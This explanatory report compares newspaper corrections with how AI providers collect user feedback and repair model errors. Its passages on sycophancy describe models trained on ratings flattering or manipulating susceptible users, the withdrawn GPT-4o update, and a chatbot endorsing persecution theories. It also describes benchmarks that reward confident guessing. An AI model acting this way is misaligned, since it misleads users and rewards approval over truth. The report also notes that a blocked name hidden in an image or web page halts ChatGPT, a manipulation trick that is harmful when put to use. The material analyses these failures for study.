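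Evidence that admitting errors helps comes mostly from what people say they value. Freitag and colleagues cite surveys in which people said they valued outlets that admit mistakes and viewed corrected errors somewhat more favourably. But when Swedish researchers added a correction about the cost of a water park to a news story, readers trusted the story no more than before. Gillmor, who had long believed that corrections would make audiences "believe you less but trust you more", called the results a disappointing surprise. He still hopes that fuller explanations might raise trust, as one reporter's candid apology raised his, but acknowledges that this needs testing.

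*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments in Chile, with 1,472 people, that found a similar downside when journalists corrected political falsehoods. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but left them trusting news less and seeing the media as more biased, especially if the falsehood had suited their own side. These journalists were correcting other people's claims, so people can't have lost trust simply because the journalists had made a mistake. An AI provider that replaced a popular falsehood with the truth might annoy the same users both by admitting an error and by contradicting them.

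### A laboratory market for accuracy

Reputation can also prevent errors before publication, if readers choose the more accurate outlet and outlets spend money on accuracy to be chosen. Rentschler and Samad (2026), in *Reducing misinformation on social media*, tested this with 201 students at Utah State University. In each round a computer drew a red or a blue ball. A student playing the sender chose the probability *q*, from 50% to 100%, that a message about the colour would be true, and paid 10(2*q* − 1)² dollars for it. Accuracy of 50% was therefore free, 70% cost $1.60, 80% cost $3.60 and 100% cost $10.

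Another student, the receiver, saw the message and its accuracy and decided whether to accept it. The receiver earned $10 for accepting a true message and lost $10 for accepting a false one. The sender earned $10 whenever the receiver accepted, whether or not the message was true, much as a website earns money from a click.

The researchers varied two features independently, which gave four versions of the game. Some receivers had two competing senders and could accept only one message. In some versions, each message had a 25% chance of a check. If a checked message was false, the computer deleted it and the sender had to pay for a new one. The senders chose these average accuracies:

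| | No fact-checking | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Two senders | 81.1% | 78.7% |

Competition raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, and fact-checking by itself had no significant effect on what senders chose. *Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* (Samad and Rentschler, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, helps explain why a lone sender chooses an accuracy between 70% and 80%. Receivers accepted 12% of messages that were 50% accurate, 44% at 60% accuracy and 90% at 70%. A sender who chose 70% could therefore expect to earn $7.40 after costs, compared with at most $6.40 at 80%, even if every receiver accepted. Once accuracy is high enough to satisfy the receiver, a sender has no financial reason to raise it further unless a rival is offering more.

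Theory predicted that fact-checking would make senders slightly lazier, because a receiver who normally insists on 70% accuracy should accept about 64% if a filter removes some false messages. Senders did not take advantage of this. By a rough calculation from the averages, fact-checking raised the share of true messages among those that reached receivers from 74% to about 80%.

According to the paper's abstract, fact-checking reduces investment in accuracy when senders compete. The evidence for this is weak because the gap between 81.1% and 78.7% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). On the same rough calculation, about 83% of the messages that passed the filter in the combined version were true, so receivers were probably no worse off.

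The game left out reputation and the decision whether to admit a mistake, both of which matter for corrections. Senders could not build a reputation because they met a different partner each round. Receivers also knew exactly how accurate each message was likely to be. People choosing between two newspapers or two chatbots don't know this, and competition can't reward accuracy that customers can't see. Published test results might give customers some of this information if the tests resemble the questions people ask.

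### Warnings to legislators and complaints about banks

Nyhan and Reifler's field experiment, *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), tested the threat of public exposure, rather than the private expense of a failed fact-check in the laboratory. Before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to randomly selected state legislators in nine US states, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. Other legislators got either a letter about a study of campaign accuracy, which did not mention fact-checkers, or no letter.

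Legislators who received the warning were substantially less likely to get a bad rating from a fact-checker or to have their accuracy questioned publicly. Few legislators in any group had either happen, so the estimate rests on a small number of cases. A politician can also avoid a bad rating by making fewer checkable claims, much as a chatbot can avoid errors by declining to answer. Still, the letters cost little more than postage, and they seem to have worked by reminding legislators of an existing risk.

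Banking offers a test of whether customers act on public complaints. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, began publishing mortgage complaints with the lenders' names. Dou and Roh, in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, found that mortgage applications then fell more at banks with more complaints in the local market. The drop was larger where borrowers were more financially sophisticated and where lenders competed harder.

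MediaBugs had hoped for this effect but never had enough readers to produce it. A mortgage is expensive enough to be worth researching, and borrowers have other lenders to choose from. Lost applications give a bank a reason to deal with the cause of its complaints, but they don't prove that it did. Most AI answers matter far less to a user than a mortgage does, so ordinary users would probably pay little attention to a public list of AI complaints. Companies choosing a model for thousands of employees might read it more carefully.

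### When reputation rewards silence

The trust experiment allows a rough estimate of when retracting an error is better for an outlet's reputation than staying silent. Suppose a retraction lowers trust by 0.11 points and ends the matter, while silence does no harm unless somebody proves the error. At a 10% chance of exposure, silence is better unless exposure would lower trust by more than 1.1 points, over a third of the scale. At a 50% chance, retracting is better if exposure would lower trust by more than 0.22 points, twice the loss from a retraction.

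Many AI errors fall at the low end of that range because only one person saw the answer, and a private report button does not change this. Exposure becomes more likely when complaints reach a regulator, a journalist or a public record.

A provider could also lose less trust when it admits an error. When a newspaper prints a correction, readers who never saw the original mistake may trust the paper less without learning anything they needed to know. An AI provider with logs could send its correction only to the users who got the false answer. That would keep the loss of trust small, but it would also hide the provider's record of errors from everyone else.

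If only one provider published every correction, it might look like the least accurate in the market even if it made the fewest errors. The bank regulator published complaints against all banks, so none could protect itself by staying quiet. Outside counts of AI errors would likewise include errors that providers had never admitted, so a provider could improve its position only by making fewer errors or fixing more of them.

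## User feedback inside AI products: what users report and what developers do with it

A chatbot user can rate an answer with one tap, while a newspaper reader who wants a correction has to find the right person and explain the mistake. Yet effort doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to reporting errors, because chatbot users still rate very few answers. Their ratings also record whether they liked an answer, which is a poor guide to whether it was true.

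### Ratings, report forms and typed objections

Most chatbots display a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down icon with each answer. In ChatGPT, a user who taps the thumbs-down can choose an issue type from a list, and picking "Safety or Legal concern" brings up further prompts. OpenAI also has a web form for content that may break the law or its terms of use, which would cover a libel but probably not a wrong date in a history answer. According to the company's help page, staff may respond to reports by applying filters that stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources, which is closer to suppressing errors than correcting them. The page has separate instructions for reporting chats, shared links, adverts and forum posts, but no mention of a reply to the user who made the report.

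When a user rates a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI receives the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of letting it train on their chats. Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation when customers of its commercial products rate an answer. This helps developers reproduce the fault, but someone who has spent an hour discussing an illness may prefer not to report the error. OpenAI is more cautious with organisations that build on its models. It says the thumbs-down button on the web page where their staff try out prompts appears only if the account owner has switched on feedback sharing.

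*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examined 40 popular products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback on the AI. The researchers then asked 24 eBay specialists to assess a selection of the feedback tools, and 13 eBay users to try a prototype. In most of the products they assessed, users couldn't tell what would happen to their feedback or who would see it. Some products showed a privacy notice only after the user's tap had sent the vote, and users usually couldn't look up what they had submitted.

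The 13 eBay customers readily chose the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful answer. For a harmful answer or a technical fault, some looked elsewhere because they thought the buttons recorded a vote that had no effect. Others expected to be able to report the problem to the chatbot itself. Several thought a list of preset reasons made a report more likely to reach the right staff, although the specialists found "irrelevant" and "inaccurate" hard to tell apart on some lists. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are, but it suggests that people can be unsure how to report a serious error even when a feedback button is easy to use.

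Many people type their objection into the conversation. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they did when a conversation went wrong. A common first move was to repeat or rephrase the request. This is the only route that gets an immediate response, but one participant complained that the chatbot "apologized but repeats the same answer". People then started a new chat, tried a rival product or did the work themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users had not known they could give feedback. A successful objection corrects the answer only for the person who typed it, unless the developer later searches its logs for such exchanges.

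### How often people give feedback

The published rates come from different products and count different things. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyses nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google's programmers use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports how often people put a heart on a message from Meta's chatbot. The ChatGPT figure comes from WildFeedback, a dataset that Sharma and colleagues cite.

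| Product | Kind of feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Google's internal coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| Google's internal coding assistant | Positive or negative tone in the next message | About 8% of turns |
| Meta AI | Heart reaction | About 0.1% of messages |
| ChatGPT | Typed feedback | 3.9% of conversations |

These rates are not directly comparable with Maier's finding that about one newspaper source in ten reported an error, because he counted only flawed stories, whereas most AI answers may contain nothing to report. The Google logs allow a fairer comparison: the 372 programmers in the sample left about 200 ratings, good and bad, but wrote roughly 2,500 messages with a negative tone. Even if every rating was a thumbs-down, they expressed dissatisfaction in messages about twelve times as often as in ratings.

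Nam and colleagues used a language model to find those messages, and it agreed with human readers on 75% of a test sample. This lets a developer collect complaints that nobody has filed, without any extra effort from users. It also helps with Hirschman's problem that a firm whose customers leave doesn't learn why. Programmers who wrote more negative messages in the first four weeks were less likely to use the assistant in the next four, though the correlation was weak (0.15). But the method detects displeasure rather than error, and the researchers point out that a correct answer may frustrate a user and a subtly wrong one may satisfy them.

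Typed feedback is often too vague to act on. Examples from the ChatGPT data include "wrong" and "The flow is not natural". Sharma and colleagues' participants said they found it hard to explain what was wrong with an answer and sometimes couldn't find the words. Better design may help. In a second study, 20 people used both ordinary ChatGPT and a version with aids for giving feedback, and they gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the aids.

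### Who checks the answers

Users can report a false answer only if they first suspect it is false. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council's research institute. About 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least some of the time, including 13% who said they always did. A quarter described comparing the answer with another source, such as a search engine.

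Those who didn't check said that they trusted the AI, that the task was unimportant, or that checking would waste the time they were trying to save. This fits Foerster's model, in which people check only when the result might change what they do. The 75% figure probably overstates how much people check, since people like to appear careful and "at least some of the time" includes those who check one answer in fifty.

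Eleven percent of respondents said they checked an answer when it looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. These users will catch a ridiculous claim, but they are much less likely to catch a plausible falsehood and least likely to catch one they already believe.

### How much an objection helps a model

AI models can find some of their own errors, so a developer might wonder whether it needs users to point them out. To test this, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with good answers to 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics. They had a model corrupt each answer in four ways, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing that condition, so it would delete every account.

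Another model then tried to improve each faulty answer, either alone or with an objection that a model had written in the role of a user. In increasing detail, the objections stated only that the answer was wrong, identified the problem, or explained how to fix it. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model fixed.

| Objection | Larger model (Gemini 3 Flash) | Smaller model (Qwen3-8B) |
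|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| States that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's text gives lower figures for the smaller model (42.7% with no objection and 77.9% with a full explanation), but the pattern is the same.

The title overstates the result for the larger model, which fixed 86% of the errors when told to improve the answer. The objections mattered for the remaining 14%. The model fixed roughly a quarter of those when told only that the answer was wrong, which is about what a thumbs-down conveys, and roughly two thirds when given a full explanation. These fractions are approximate because the two less detailed levels of feedback used a smaller sample of 400 faulty answers.

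Objections from real conversations seemed to help even more. They raised the larger model's success rate from 70% to 89% and the smaller one's from 26% to 53%. This evidence is weaker because an AI judge decided whether each revision addressed the objection, and human annotators often disagreed with the judge. Agreement was 0.24 for the real conversations and 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

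The AI judge also often failed to pick the correct revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the larger model had fixed the error only when given an objection, and had the judge choose between the two revisions without seeing the objection. It chose the correct one in 55% of the planted cases and 34% of the real ones. The judge seemed to favour changes of style over changes of substance. A developer that used a model to sort valid complaints from mistaken ones might therefore dismiss the complaints most useful for correcting its models.

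The experiment did not test mistaken complaints, since every planted error was an actual error. The researchers' filter classed only 48% of real feedback as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. Much of the rest reflected personal taste. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan.

### Why ratings can reward a false answer

Suppose 100 people who share a false belief ask a chatbot about it. Twenty check the answer and rate it on accuracy, while the other 80 give a thumbs-up if it agrees with them. A true answer gets 20 thumbs-up and a false one that confirms their belief gets 80. The true answer does better only if more than half of the users check. If the twenty check only answers that surprise them, they also approve the false answer because it matches what they believe, and it gets all 100.

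These ratings can affect the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually combine several scores, or reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. If user approval has too much weight, the model can learn to please people even when that makes its answers less correct or less safe.

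Researchers had warned about sycophancy before it became a public problem. Work from 2023 found that human feedback can encourage it. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest. Later studies have looked at real users.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart from users, then used its predictions as a reward signal alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the original but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts and lost little helpfulness. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and when the researchers optimized too hard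 for hearts, the model began closing conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The predictor also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. These results are evidence that training on ratings can make a model worse at other goals, but they don't show how many falsehoods it produces, because Meta did not report factual accuracy separately.

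*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, found a related pattern in conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. It used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that might leave people with false beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. In some of these, Claude had endorsed elaborate theories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up more often than average.

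People who leave ratings may differ from other users, and some may sincerely want a chatbot to decide things for them, so the pattern doesn't prove that the risky behaviour caused the approval. But the researchers also found about 50 apparent cases of users who had acted on distorted beliefs that Claude had encouraged, and most of these users still held the beliefs. Even an easy complaint channel won't get reports from users who are grateful for the error.

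### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

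Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no pre-launch test for it despite having discussed the risk. The standard tests looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

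Ratings had influenced that decision twice. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs data, and its A/B tests also measured thumbs data, along with which answers people preferred and how much they used the product. A model that had learned to win approval would probably do well on such tests, so they were a poor check for this fault. The testers could catch it because they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, rather than reporting how much they had enjoyed the conversation.

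The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that the model had become obsequious, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

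OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this" in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Neither of its accounts gives the number of complaints or separates ratings from written reports and public criticism. Since favourable reactions from users had helped get the update released, the people who described its faults probably did more to get it withdrawn.

Wolf River Electric could still find the false lawsuit claim in Google's results about fourteen months after it discovered the error. OpenAI acted far faster on ChatGPT's flattery, for reasons other than its rating buttons. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and any of them could notice the flattery in their own chats and post an example. Those users were also customers who could leave. The repair was unusually easy because OpenAI could return to a working earlier version. None of these conditions applies to a false claim about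 one small company.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction, invite some users to try models before launch, and announce even subtle updates. These commitments addressed weaknesses OpenAI had found in its own process, but they did not include telling people who report an error what happened to their report.

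### Ratings compared with newspaper complaints

Think Signs complained to the Bournemouth Echo about a particular photograph, explained why it was misleading and expected a reply. A thumbs-down applies to a whole answer, which might contain ten sentences with only one of them false. Unless the user adds a comment, the developer can't tell whether the problem was that sentence, the tone or a refusal the user resented. The experiment with planted errors suggests that asking for the false sentence and a source would make reports much more useful, but fewer people would finish the form.

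Ratings have one advantage over complaints, which is that a developer can combine millions of them and might find a behavioural error that no single user could prove. But in the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI could learn from combined ratings only that people liked the model, not whether it was flattering them. To find that out, it needed either a test designed to detect flattery or people who would describe it.

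In-product feedback also differs from a complaint to an editor in whether the sender can expect a reply. An editor who rejects a complaint usually faces someone who knows about the refusal and can go to a regulator, whereas a developer can ignore a thumbs-down without anyone finding out, including the user who sent it. Even in their design guidance, Frik and colleagues don't call for individual replies. They recommend thanking users and assuring them that the company takes feedback seriously, although it is unlikely to follow up with each person. Some of their participants had doubted that anyone would read the reports, and such an assurance gives them no way to find out.

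*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) is more positive. It concludes that OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek respond to users' concerns by changing how they train and test their models. Its main evidence is that newer chatbots gave more specific answers than older ones to questions about topics such as self-harm and privacy. But chatbots' answers are unreliable evidence of their developers' practices, as the paper acknowledges. GPT-4o answered that OpenAI trains on conversations only if users opt in, while GPT-5 answered that it may do so unless they opt out. More specific answers also don't show whether complaints, lawsuits or ordinary product development caused the change.

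Aaronson and Moreno have stronger evidence for their finding that none of the four developers' websites named a person responsible for users' concerns. They want governments to require developers to have such a person, along with a portal for complaints. The Washington Post's experience suggests why a named person might matter, since corrections there sped up after the paper began pestering particular editors.

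Georgetown Law (2025) listed questions for AI companies about sycophancy, including how many complaints they receive, what percentage of complainants get a confirmation or a resolution, and how long that takes. Maier could measure how often newspapers corrected the flawed stories that sources had reported to them. To measure this for a chatbot, a researcher would need the company's complaint figures and would then have to repeat the original questions several times in different words to see whether the false answers had gone.

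## Engineering evidence on repairing a model's errors

Even if a complaint to Google had quoted the false sentence about Wolf River Electric and proved that Minnesota's attorney general had never sued the company, an engineer would still have had to work out what to change, because a language model has no stored sentence to delete. The table compares seven options for repair. Providers rarely publish what repairs cost, so the speeds and costs are rough estimates based on how each method works.

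| Repair | Speed and cost | If the question is reworded | What else it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the web page | Hours, if the page's owner agrees | Helps only if that page caused the error | Little |
| Change retrieval | Hours to days | Holds unless the new wording brings in other pages | May hide useful pages |
| Add an instruction | Minutes | Usually holds | Makes every request longer |
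| Filter by name | Minutes, plus a small cost per question | Holds while the name appears | Blocks true statements and namesakes |
| Train further | Days, plus retesting | Depends on the variety of the training text | The model may raise the subject unprompted |
| Edit the weights | Minutes to compute, longer to test | Often fails | Answers to unrelated questions |
| Wait for the next model | Months, at no extra cost | Unpredictable | The error stays up in the meantime |

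### Changing what the model reads

Correcting the web source works when the source is wrong. Wolf River alleges that none of the four pages Google cited supported the lawsuit claim, so it had no page to correct. Two Munich publishers had the same problem when AI Overviews tied them to scams. According to Techdirt, the court found that the connection did not appear in any of the linked sources. A firm in this position can publish a denial and hope the search software picks it up, but this adds another page where the firm's name appears next to the word "lawsuit".

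The provider can also change retrieval, the step that selects pages for the model to read. For example, it could give court records more weight or leave out pages about other solar companies when somebody asks about Wolf River.

Adding retrieval to a chatbot can remove an error that nobody worked on. ChatGPT once falsely described a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, as a murderer. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that the chatbot later stopped doing so, and that the privacy group noyb attributed this to its new access to the internet. The false association may still be in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and could come back when the chatbot answers without searching. Retrieval has made answers more accurate "but not 100%", according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, and Google's AI Overviews were already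 searching the web when they invented the lawsuit.

### Instructions and filters

The quickest repair is to add a sentence to the model's standing instructions, such as "The attorney general of Minnesota has not sued Wolf River Electric." The model receives this sentence with every question, so it can apply the correction to wordings that nobody anticipated. But the provider also pays to process the sentence when the question is unrelated. That cost is negligible for one sentence but not for 50,000, which would make the instructions longer than a novel.

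A provider with many complaints would more likely use a filter, which checks each question or answer and intervenes only when it finds a match. *ICCU* (2026), a study of removal requests that arrive one after another, describes two simple filters. One gives a language model a list of names and asks it whether the question is about anyone on the list. The other adds a small classifier to a model whose weights stay fixed. Each new request requires adding to the list or retraining the classifier.

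A name filter blocks a false claim under almost any rewording because it depends only on the name. It would therefore also block Wolf River's address and customer reviews, not just the lawsuit claim. A more precise filter could look for the claim itself, but someone would have to define the claim and test the filter on many wordings of it.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat whenever the name David Mayer came up. It did so even when the user typed the name backwards. 404 Media found that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, also ended the chat with an error message.

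The practice probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower. He threatened to sue OpenAI unless it fixed the error within 28 days, and in April 2023 the company agreed to filter out the false statements.

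Zittrain asked OpenAI about the blocks and described its answer in an essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025). OpenAI had written the patch in early 2023, left it largely unmodified, and had something more refined "on its to-do list". It had blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept inventing things about the person. Zittrain had never complained, but OpenAI had apparently spot-checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors and blocked his name because of what it found.

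Turley had complained publicly after ChatGPT accused him of sexual harassment and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article. He said OpenAI never contacted him. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI, yet Ars Technica found that his name did not make ChatGPT stop responding.

The blocks caused other problems. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. One researcher hid Mayer's name in faint type in an image of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could stop ChatGPT from reading a page by including a blocked name in the text. The filter also did not apply to the version of OpenAI's models that other companies build into their products, so the same falsehoods could still have appeared in those products.

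OpenAI unblocked David Mayer's name by 3 December 2024 and said one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported that Turley's name still produced an error in April 2025. There seems to be no later public account of whether OpenAI removed the remaining blocks or built the refined version.

Such a patch is appealing because adding a name to a list takes minutes, and the person who complained can no longer find the false statement, so the complaint usually ends there. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats. In an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

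Users lose more from this than the complainant does. Someone who had read that Turley was accused of harassment and went back to check would have got an error message, which might have looked like confirmation. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) doubted that executives would be motivated to fix this without liability, and raised the idea of a "positive right to be known". Such a right has no established American precedent, and a law forcing a company to produce statements about people would raise its own problems. Zittrain more modestly proposes that providers disclose such interventions and that an independent body keep a record of them, as Harvard's Lumen database does for demands to remove search results. Zittrain could at least have learned from such a record that he was on the list.

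### Training the model again

Further training changes the weights, so in principle it can replace a falsehood with the truth. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how to implant facts in models, describes a method that trains the model on invented documents. A language model lists types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then specific ideas for each type. It writes, critiques and revises the documents, and the developer trains the target model on the results. For Wolf River, these documents might describe the attorney general's real lawsuits and state in many different ways that the company was not a defendant.

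As a side effect, the trained model mentioned the implanted fact too often in answers to unrelated questions, unless training included precautions such as starting each document with a marker that the model does not learn to reproduce. A correction for Wolf River Electric would be of little help to the company if it led a chatbot to keep telling people, in unrelated conversations, that nobody was suing it.

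A developer can also try to train a claim out of a model, which researchers call unlearning. The simplest kind, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse to make a text less probable. Unlearning is much harder than dropping a link from a search engine because, as *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains, a language model stores information across its weights with no direct connection to the training data. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), true removal often means changing all the weights, which is difficult at scale and may make the model less useful. The survey therefore treats suppression as the more pragmatic choice.

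Unlearning can also replace one falsehood with another. In an example from *GUARD* (2026), researchers made models forget the genre of an author called Nikolai Abilov. After gradient ascent, the model's reasoning led to the unsupported answer "Kazakhstani Literature". A second method produced a different invented genre, and a third produced garbled text and no answer. A model that had unlearned the lawsuit against Wolf River might similarly invent a bankruptcy.

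The original claim may also remain in the model. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge. It also describes the main tests of unlearning, which use fictitious authors, Harry Potter books and news articles, hazardous science, and 200 famous people. None of these is much like a false claim about a small company. The tests also focus on whether the model has forgotten something, so a method can do well on them even if the model doesn't give users a true answer.

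Suppression is getting cheaper as well. *Nullify* (2026) presents a method that alters a model's internal signals while it is answering, without changing its weights. The method costs roughly a tenth as much as unlearning by retraining, which would let a provider with many users "afford to honor every deletion request". *Nullify* warns that the method could also be used to quietly hide facts about public figures and events, and recommends that anyone who uses it disclose the categories of content they remove.

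### Editing one association

Knowledge editing is meant to correct individual facts in a model. In the most common approach, software locates the layers that contribute most to the association between a subject and a fact, then calculates a small change to their weights so that the model gives a new answer. A good edit changes the answer to the original question and to rewordings of it, but leaves unrelated answers unchanged.

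For years the published results on model editing looked excellent, partly because the tests were easy. Many evaluators used teacher forcing: they gave the model the correct answer so far and checked only whether it predicted the next piece. In real use, the model has to build on its own words, and one wrong word can make the rest wrong. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three editing methods both ways, using 1,000 questions and a fairly small open model, Llama 3 8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the new fact.

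| Model | Original question, with hints | Original question, no hints | Reworded, with hints | Reworded, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 44.9 | 16.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 92.1 | 67.8 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 89.4 | 64.8 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 49.2 |

An unedited model scored 46% in the first row, which shows how generous the hints were. Without the hints, even the best method failed on about a third of reworded questions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a similar drop when researchers made only one edit at a time. Under realistic conditions, the score of an older method, ROME, fell from 95.5% to 58.5% on one set of questions and from 74.4% to 41.1% on rewordings.

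Gu and colleagues then offered the edited models a choice between the old answer and the new one, in some versions with "uncertain" as a third option. The models picked the new answer much less often than expected from their earlier scores. When asked directly, one model gave the edited answer, "DC Universe", but in the multiple-choice test it went back to its original answer, "New Gods".

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports the most important finding for Wolf River. It tested edited models with negated questions. If an edit makes "English" the answer to a question about a person's language, the model shouldn't answer "English" when asked which language the person does not speak. The edited models usually gave the edited answer anyway, at almost the same rate as when the question had no negation. They had apparently learned to produce a word whenever the subject came up. Wolf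 River needs a model to learn that something did not happen, and these methods seem particularly bad at that.

Edits can also harm the rest of the model. AlphaEdit lowered the share of correct answers to unrelated questions from 16.2% to 12.4% in the test without hints, though the drop was smaller, from 44.4% to 42.1%, when a more lenient AI judge graded the answers. Gu and colleagues found that repeated edits leave traces that make later changes harder to reverse. A provider that edited its model for each valid complaint would therefore have to keep checking that new edits had not undone earlier ones.

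These results may understate how well edits work in current products. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that some classic methods did unexpectedly well on the latest models in ordinary chatbot conversations, though it still calls the way edits carry over to new questions "far from satisfactory". A provider that wants to remove one false sentence within a day still has little reason to choose an edit over a filter.

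### Waiting for the next model

A provider's cheapest response to a complaint is to do nothing and hope that its next model gets the answer right. Whether it does depends partly on what developers reward during training and testing. Adam Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual tests reward guessing. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

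Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets four of them right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite giving 36 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 28 and the first would still score 60. More generally, if a test deducts *k* points for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*), so with no penalty, guessing helps whenever that chance is above zero.

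Kalai and his co-authors don't think more specialised hallucination tests will solve this, because developers would still compete on the main ones. They want the main tests to be scored differently. In November 2025, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* listed eight of the most widely cited tests, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, that still gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Axios reports that newer models may hallucinate less, but that their remaining false answers are harder to spot because they sound polished.

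The argument about incentives is convincing, but it understates developers' responsibility a little. A company can train its model to admit ignorance and accept a lower score, just as a newspaper can print corrections that its rivals don't. Changing the tests would make this easier, but training would still reward bluffing because the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones. The change might not have helped Wolf River either, because a model that misreads a page about another company's lawsuit may not be uncertain at all.

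### Repairs that reach every user

Blocking a name can't fix sycophancy, so a provider has to change how the model behaves with everyone. This costs more, but the cost is spread over many more people. If a repair costs £200,000 to train and test, and ten million users see the fault, the repair pays for itself once the fault costs the provider 2p per user in lost business. For a false claim that 10,000 people see, the loss would have to reach £20 per person to justify the same spending. The provider is therefore likely to repair the sycophancy but only block the false claim.

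Some behavioural repairs are also quick. OpenAI could reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update because it still had the earlier version. In 2025 it began testing a system that switches ChatGPT to a different model for messages on sensitive or emotional topics, according to a statement by its head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025). The switch applies to one message at a time, and users can find out which model is answering by asking ChatGPT.

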